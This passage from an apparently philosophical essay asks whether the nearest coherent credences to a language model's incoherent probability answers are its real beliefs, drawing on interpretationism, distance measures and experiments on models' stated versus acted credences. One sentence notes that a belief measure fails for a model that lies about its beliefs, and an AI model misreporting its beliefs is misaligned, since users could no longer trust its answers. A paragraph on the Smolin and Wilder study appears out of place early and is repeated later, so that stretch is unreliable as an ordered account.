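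The results also help the tester choose a correction. Averaging is enough for errors that vary between sessions, and projection improves the averages further when the remaining errors are independent. If the answers are steadily pulled towards the middle, the tester can correct this by inverting the fitted line before projecting. Neither repetition nor a fixed formula will help with persistent errors that differ from item to item, so the tester needs outside evidence about which answer is wrong.

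## Whether the nearest coherent credences are the model's own

If a model's answers are coherent credences plus random noise, projection estimates those credences. But this hypothesis assumes that there are coherent credences to estimate, and Potash found that noise from rewording doesn't explain all the incoherence of some models. In the running example, the answers are 0.7 for "warm", 0.1 for "rainy" and 0.3 for "warm and rainy", and Euclidean projection changes the last two to 0.2. The model never gave 0.2 as an answer, but 0.2 could still be its real credence in rain, a credence it would do better to adopt, or one its answers commit it to. It could also be a summary of responses that don't express any belief.

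### The case for calling them the model's credences

Interpretationists hold that an agent's beliefs are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour. Ramsey tied degrees of belief to how people are prepared to act, and Donald Davidson and David Lewis later based general accounts of belief and desire on interpretation. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a recent version by Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. On this view, no hidden number inside the system could show the attribution to be wrong.

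*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares credences with mass. We say that a chunk of iron has a mass of 2 kg because of how it behaves on a balance, not because a number is written inside it. We can likewise treat a credence of 0.2 as a summary of how an agent is disposed to choose. A single choice or answer is then only evidence of the credence. The textbook gives an example in which a choice doesn't match the credence. Someone may be nearly certain that they will buy no bets today, yet they shouldn't pay $0.90 for a ticket on that claim, because buying the ticket would make the claim false.

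Interpreters also follow a principle of charity and prefer to see an agent as largely consistent and responsive to its evidence. This often makes projection seem obviously right. If a forecaster gives 0.33 to each of three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, almost anyone would say the forecaster's credence in each is one third, which is the nearest coherent assignment, even though the forecaster never stated it.

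Representation theorems support the interpretationist when the agent's answers are exactly coherent. As Andrews explains, these theorems prove that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective, such as a probability function, rationalises it. When the answers break the axioms, no probability function fits them perfectly, and the theorem doesn't determine which imperfect fit is best. Projection fills this gap by selecting the coherent assignment closest to the agent's answers.

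Some evidence also suggests that a model's internal state contains better probabilities than its answers do. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu and Yan (2025) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the embeddings of complementary events, under the constraint that the two probabilities sum to 1. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. The recovered probabilities were more coherent than the ones the models reported, and close to the true ones. The constraint explains the coherence, but it doesn't explain why the probabilities were close to the true ones. Even so, when a model answers or acts, it does not necessarily use the information that a second network can extract from its embeddings.

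### The attributed credence depends on the distance and the questions

The interpretationist needs a definite answer to what the model believes about rain, and projection doesn't supply one. The table gives the corrected credence in "rainy" for the original three answers, and for the same answers plus a fourth, "not rainy" at 0.9:

| Distance | Three answers | With "not rainy" at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
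| Euclidean | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| KL, coherent value first | 0.179 | 0.148 |
| KL, stated value first | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| Total absolute | anything from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Largest single change | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The differences within a column matter because they predict different behaviour. Suppose someone offers the model a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price of $0.19. The model should buy the ticket if its credence in rain is 0.2 and refuse if its credence is 0.179. The three stated answers give no reason to prefer either prediction.

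The differences between the columns are harder to accept, because they show that the credence attributed to the model depends on which questions the tester happened to repeat. "Not rainy" at 0.9 agrees exactly with "rainy" at 0.1, so it adds no new opinion. But the projection now counts 0.1 twice, and the Euclidean result becomes (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.167. If the tester replaced the negation with ten rewordings of "rainy", each answered at 0.1, the result would fall to 0.117. Keeping the negation and adding "not both warm and rainy" at 0.7 would restore every value in the first column.

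An interpretationist can reply that the fourth answer is new evidence about the model. An independent answer would show that the model's low estimate of rain is stable, so the interpreter should move towards 0.1. This reply is fair if the answers come from separate sessions, but the projection shifts by the same amount if the model saw its earlier answer and subtracted 0.1 from 1.

The largest-change distance measures only the biggest change, so repetitions and negations that agree with earlier answers don't affect it, but it also leaves out every conflict except the worst.

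Nine models answered prompts about 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a social deduction game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 prompts per case, all about the same uncertain event. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating on a five-point scale, and thirteen asked for decisions, including whether to accept bets at various odds.

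They then assumed that a single hidden number z, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 responses. The stated probability varies randomly around z, and the chance of choosing the action that suits the event rises with z:

log odds of acting = α + β × (log odds of z)

where α and β describe how the model responds to a particular prompt and β is positive. After estimating these values on some cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from some of the responses and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. They remained accurate for types of decision and subject areas that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

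The corrected credences are also uncharitable. Every distance in the table gives "rainy" and "warm and rainy" the same value, so rain on a day that isn't warm has probability zero. An agent with those credences would bet against cool rain at any odds. Nothing in the model's answers suggests such certainty, and a charitable interpreter might prefer 0.7, 0.22 and 0.18, which are slightly further from the answers but give cool rain a probability of 0.04. The nearest coherent assignment is therefore not always the most sensible interpretation, even for someone who accepts interpretationism.

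### Ranges, purposes and content invariance

One response is to report a range. For the three original answers, the corrected credence in rain lies between 0.1 and 0.3 under every distance in the table. This range still predicts that the model will buy a ticket on rain for less than $0.10 and sell one for more than $0.30. But its limits are the two conflicting answers, so it doesn't resolve the conflict. Narrowing the range requires a reason to exclude some distances or reliability weights.

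Another response is to choose the distance according to a stated purpose. Someone who will score forecasts by the Brier score should use Euclidean distance, and someone who will use the log score should use KL divergence with the coherent value first. This is the right way to choose a correction but an odd way to find out what a model believes, because two users with different scoring rules would attribute different credences to the same model from the same answers. A more suitable purpose for the interpretationist is predicting the model's other behaviour. The best distance is then the one that yields the coherent credences most useful for predicting that behaviour, and finding it requires an experiment.

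Hess and Levine propose a property that deals directly with redundant answers. Suppose a meteorologist gives rain 40% and clouds 70%. If rain requires clouds and the sky is either cloudy or sunny, the meteorologist has implicitly given 30% to sun and 30% to clouds without rain. Saying so explicitly adds nothing, so it shouldn't affect how we combine this forecast with other people's. Hess and Levine call a method content invariant if it gives the same result for any two coherent sets of credences with the same content. They achieve this as follows:

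1. For each expert, list all the events whose probabilities follow from the stated ones by addition and subtraction.
2. Keep only the smallest events, meaning those that contain no other possible event on the list.
3. Average the expert's disagreement with a candidate assignment over these events, so that experts who state more don't count for more.
4. Choose the coherent assignment with the lowest total disagreement across experts.

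The method assumes that each expert is coherent. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because the answers imply a probability of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 for "rainy but not warm". To apply the method to one incoherent model, the tester has to divide its answers into coherent groups and treat each group as an expert. With squared differences as the measure of disagreement, the result depends on the division:

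| Division of the answers | Corrected "rainy" |
|---|---|
| each answer in its own group | 0.2 |
| "warm" and "rainy" together, "warm and rainy" alone | 0.233 |
| "warm" and "warm and rainy" together, "rainy" alone | 0.167 |

Adding "not rainy" at 0.9 to the group that contains "rainy" changes none of these results, so content invariance holds within a group. But a tester who asks every question in a separate session has no obvious reason to group the answers. If "not rainy" forms its own group alongside three other single-answer groups, the result is 0.167 again. The method replaces an arbitrary choice of questions with a choice of groups. This is an improvement only if something about the model, such as a shared line of reasoning, determines which answers belong together.

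### The case for the stated numbers

On a more literal view, the model's credence in rain is 0.1, its credence in warm rain is 0.3, and the two conflict. Staffel's work on measuring incoherence assumes something like this about people, that their credences can themselves be incoherent. If the nearest coherent credences were always people's real credences, everyone would be coherent, and the degree of incoherence would only measure how badly people report their opinions.

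The literal view is most convincing when a forecaster acts on its incoherent credences. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to each of three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, and for each outcome buys a $0.90 ticket that pays $1 if it occurs. Projection gives one third to each outcome, but someone with those credences would refuse all three tickets at that price.

Incoherent numbers can meet quite demanding standards for being an agent's real opinions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set two conditions that a stated probability should meet if it explains an agent's decisions:

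- *Sufficiency.* Once we know the stated probability, the agent's action carries no further information about whether the event is true. Otherwise, the agent knew more than it said.
- *Guidance.* As the stated probability rises, the agent shifts towards actions that pay off better if the event is true.

Neither condition constrains how the probabilities of different events relate to each other, so an agent can satisfy both and still be incoherent. Yamin and colleagues also conclude that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the probability axioms. In their tests on four medical diagnosis tasks, models that did well on these conditions didn't necessarily do well on a version of the law of total probability.

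In the same tests, the model's action carried some information about the patient's condition beyond its stated probability in all 16 combinations of model and task. Using the action as well as the stated probability to predict the condition reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The literal view is therefore limited, because a stated number can leave out some of what the model acts on, although this doesn't make the projected number a better one.

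If the numbers a model states are its credences, projection gives advice about how to change them. By the dominance theorem, correcting incoherent credences this way would lower the model's total penalty in every world, provided the distance used matches the penalty. The advice depends on the choice of distance, but that is harmless because advice can reasonably depend on the recipient's purposes. The literal view has a different difficulty, since a model's answers can change with the language or format of the question. Someone who holds this view has to say either that the model's credence in rain changes with the prompt or that one format reveals it better than the others.

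### The case for commitments

People can be committed to claims they don't believe. Someone who accepts a set of axioms is committed to every theorem that follows, including theorems they have never considered. By analogy, projection might give the credences that a model's answers commit it to, whether or not the model has them.

Matta and colleagues come close to this position. They define a model's confidence in an answer by a single coherent probability function, which they call a "normative reference object". They use it as a standard for the reported confidences to meet, and don't assume that the model's actual state matches it.

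The idea works well for coherent answers. The meteorologist who gives rain 40% and clouds 70% is committed to 30% for clouds without rain, because no other number is compatible with the two forecasts. The analogy is weaker for incoherent answers. A model that gives "rainy" 0.1 is committed to at most 0.1 for "warm and rainy", but if it also gives "warm and rainy" 0.3, it is committed to at least 0.3 for "rainy". Changing both values to 0.2 satisfies neither commitment.

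The answers imply only that at least one of them should change. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, make the same point about coherence requirements in general, which call for a change but may not specify how to make it. Adding the Brier score as an agreed aim narrows the options, but 0.2 is still just one of many acceptable repairs. The commitment view is therefore better suited to working out what coherent answers imply than to choosing between incoherent ones.

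### The case that there are only responses

Andrews and Sarkar qualify their results by noting that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its "true" beliefs in any meaningful sense. A stronger claim is that the model has no such beliefs, so projection summarises a set of outputs, as an average summarises a set of measurements.

Hofweber and colleagues argue for this claim about some models. They distinguish irrational things, which fall short of the norms of rationality, from arational things, to which those norms don't apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, and a toaster is arational. To decide where a language model belongs, they start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. Other mental states don't work this way. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone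 who only imagines it has not.

The internal states of a model trained only to predict text succeed when they predict the text well. A false picture of the world would not be a defect if it predicted the text better, so by this standard the model has no beliefs. It also has no reason to be coherent, because it learns from text that contradicts itself, whereas people learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Replacing such a model's answers with the nearest coherent credences would therefore not correct an error in the model.

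The conclusion is different for models with further training. When human raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states may then count as beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera, or deliberately choosing true texts for its training, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the link to truth is indirect. But developers normally give chatbots some training of this kind, so the argument doesn't show that a chatbot's answers are mere responses.

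For these models, the paper defines credence by how readily the model agrees. Ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, and do the same for all the ways of disagreeing:

credence in p = P(agree)/(P(agree) + P(disagree))

Suppose a model agrees with a statement with probability 0.30, disagrees with probability 0.20 and otherwise avoids the question. Under this definition, its credence is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. Asked about the negation, it might agree and disagree with probability 0.25 each, which gives a credence of 0.5. The two credences sum to 1.1. The definition doesn't require them to sum to 1, so it allows a model to have incoherent credences. Anyone who accepts the definition therefore has a reason to favour the measured credences over the projected ones. Hofweber and colleagues note that the definition fails for a model that lies about what it believes.

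Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when something inside a model counts as a representation of belief. They propose four criteria:

- accuracy
- coherence
- uniformity across different subjects
- use, meaning that the representation affects what the model does.

Experiments also show the limits of relying on any one criterion. For example, projection makes any set of numbers coherent, even random ones, so the coherence of a projected credence is no evidence that the model holds it. Use is the most important criterion here because the tester computes the projection outside the model. The projected number describes the model only if the model behaves as though it had that credence.

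### Whether a small distance makes attribution more plausible

Hess and Levine suggest that a model's beliefs, when it has any, arise from many internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. If probes of those heuristics give nearly coherent credences, we might conclude that the model "has beliefs" about the claims. If the credences are far from coherent, the model may have no beliefs about the claims, or the probes may have missed the right heuristics.

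A small distance does help in one way: the choice of correction hardly matters. If the model had given "warm and rainy" 0.11 instead of 0.3, every distance in the table would put "rainy" between 0.10 and 0.11. Adding consistent answers could move the result only within that range, and the choice of distance would affect only $1 bets on "rainy" that cost between 10 and 11 cents.

But a small distance to the nearest coherent credences is not enough to attribute those credences to the model. A program that answers 0.5 to every question about unrelated claims and their negations is perfectly coherent. The distance can also vary greatly for the same model. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, asking about all 14 events together almost eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, while some irrelevant remarks increased it several times. If having beliefs depended on a small distance, the model would gain or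 lose them as the prompt changed.

This variation also makes it hard to defend a threshold. As Andrews and Sarkar emphasise, the largest-change distance never falls when a tester adds events, so a model under the limit on a short list may exceed it on a longer one. Rounding and random variation provide a principled lower limit, below which the answers give no evidence of incoherence, but there is no comparable upper limit above which a model has no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder point out that people also contradict themselves and violate the probability axioms, and we still explain their actions by their beliefs.

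A threshold can be reasonable for a particular decision. If every plausible correction puts the probability of rain at 0.3 or below, and a farmer should cover the crops only when it exceeds 0.5, disagreement between the corrections doesn't affect what the farmer should do.

A large distance is equally hard to interpret. Matta and colleagues hold that a violation of the probability rules shows that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the measurement doesn't reflect them faithfully, or both. They would attribute it to the beliefs only if the measurement passed separate tests, such as giving the same result for different wordings. They found monotonicity violations on 31% of questions using SliCK, an existing sampling measure, but it fails that test because its value changed by 0.163 on average when they reworded a question. By their criterion, we can't attribute the violations to the model's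 beliefs alone, although the paper treats them as failures of the model.

### Which answers belong to one believer

Calling the credences "the model's own" also assumes that all the answers come from a single believer. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

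Even in a single role, a model can reach different views in different sessions. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Once a model had reasoned its way to a view, it tended to keep that view within the session, but it reached a different one in another session.

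Projecting answers from several sessions may therefore blend different sets of credences. Suppose one session would give "rainy" and "warm and rainy" 0.1 each, and another would give both 0.3. Both sessions are coherent, but a tester who takes "rainy" from the first and "warm and rainy" from the second will get 0.2 for each after projection, which neither session would have given. At most, the result describes the model's general tendency. To get one session's credences, a tester has to ask each question after the same reasoning, without letting the model see its answers to the others.

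### A test by prediction

If credences are whatever predicts behaviour, we can test whether the projected credences are the model's. The tester fits the credences to some of the model's answers and then checks whether the projected or the stated numbers better predict other answers and choices between bets. For the running example, the two sets of numbers make these predictions:

| Held-out question or choice | Stated credences | Euclidean projection |
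|---|---|---|
| Probability of "not rainy" | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Buy a $1 ticket on "rainy" for $0.15? | no | yes |
| Buy a $1 ticket on "warm and rainy" for $0.25? | yes | no |
| Take a free $1 ticket on "rainy" or on "warm and rainy"? | "warm and rainy" | no preference |
| Probability of "rainy but not warm" | −0.2, which is impossible | 0 |

The separately priced tickets are the best evidence, because when both tickets appear in the same prompt, the model can infer that "rainy" pays whenever "warm and rainy" does, and it may choose correctly by logic without using any credence. The last row could be evidence against both sides, since the model may well answer 0.05.

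A fair test needs some precautions:

- The held-out items should be new propositions and bets. Repeating the original questions would favour the stated numbers, because a model often gives the same answer again.
- The tester should choose the distance on one set of questions and make the comparison on another.
- The comparison should include a projection with deliberately false logical relations. Pulling noisy answers towards each other can improve predictions even when the logic is wrong, so the real projection has to do better than this control.
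- A simple rule, such as predicting the model's average answer to that type of question, provides a minimum standard.

If the projected credences did best, the interpretationist would have good grounds for attributing them to the model. If the stated credences did best, that would support the literal view. If neither did better than the simple rule, there would be little reason to speak of credences at all. The commitment view doesn't predict any particular result, because agents often fail to act on their commitments.

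No published study seems to have run this comparison. Smolin and Wilder come closest. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a social deduction game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts about one uncertain event. It gave a numerical probability in response to one prompt, a rating on a five-point scale in response to two, and a decision in response to the other thirteen, including whether to accept bets at various odds.

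They then assumed that a single hidden number z, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 responses. The stated probability varies randomly around z, and the chance of choosing the action that suits the event rises with z:

log odds of acting = α + β × (log odds of z)

where α and β describe how the model responds to a particular prompt and β is positive. After estimating these values on some cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from some of the responses and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. They remained accurate for types of decision and subject areas that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

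This is strong evidence against the view that capable models produce only disconnected responses. It doesn't favour projected credences over stated ones, because each case concerned a single event, with no linked events whose numbers could conflict. A model could have one hidden number per event and still assign 0.1 to "rainy" and 0.3 to "warm and rainy". For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together, which leaves limited room for a corrected number to do better on a single event.

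Much of the evidence also concerns how credences rank, so it would miss a correction that moved every credence by the same amount. A test of projection has to compare the credences' actual values, and *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to infer these from decisions. A model decides whether to act at a series of probability thresholds, and the point where it switches reveals its credence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 made consistent series of decisions in at least 95% of instances. Revealed and stated credences were closer in these models than in Llama 4 or in Qwen 3.6 without reasoning. Nobody has yet compared revealed credences for linked events, such as "rainy" and "warm and rainy", with the stated and projected ones.

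Bets can also mislead if the payoffs themselves change the belief. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found that small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, changed their stated probabilities once payoffs appeared, and also acted against the probabilities they stated. To separate the two failures, the researchers averaged five estimates based on the evidence alone, and then asked in a new session for both a probability and a decision. Random variation makes some difference between the two probabilities inevitable. If the payoffs had no effect, the average size of the difference would be

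√(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5)

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the probabilities stated with the decisions, and σ₂ that of the earlier estimates. If both are 0.05, the result is 0.044, so only a larger average difference is evidence that payoffs affected the belief.

The researchers then trained the models to keep their original probability and choose the action it implies. This made the models' decisions much more consistent with their beliefs, often even in subject areas and with payoff descriptions left out of the training. But it links each probability to the decisions based on it without making different probabilities coherent with each other. A model trained this way that gave "rainy" 0.1 and "warm and rainy" 0.3 should bet at those prices. The stated numbers would then do better on the prediction test, because the developers had trained the model to act on them.
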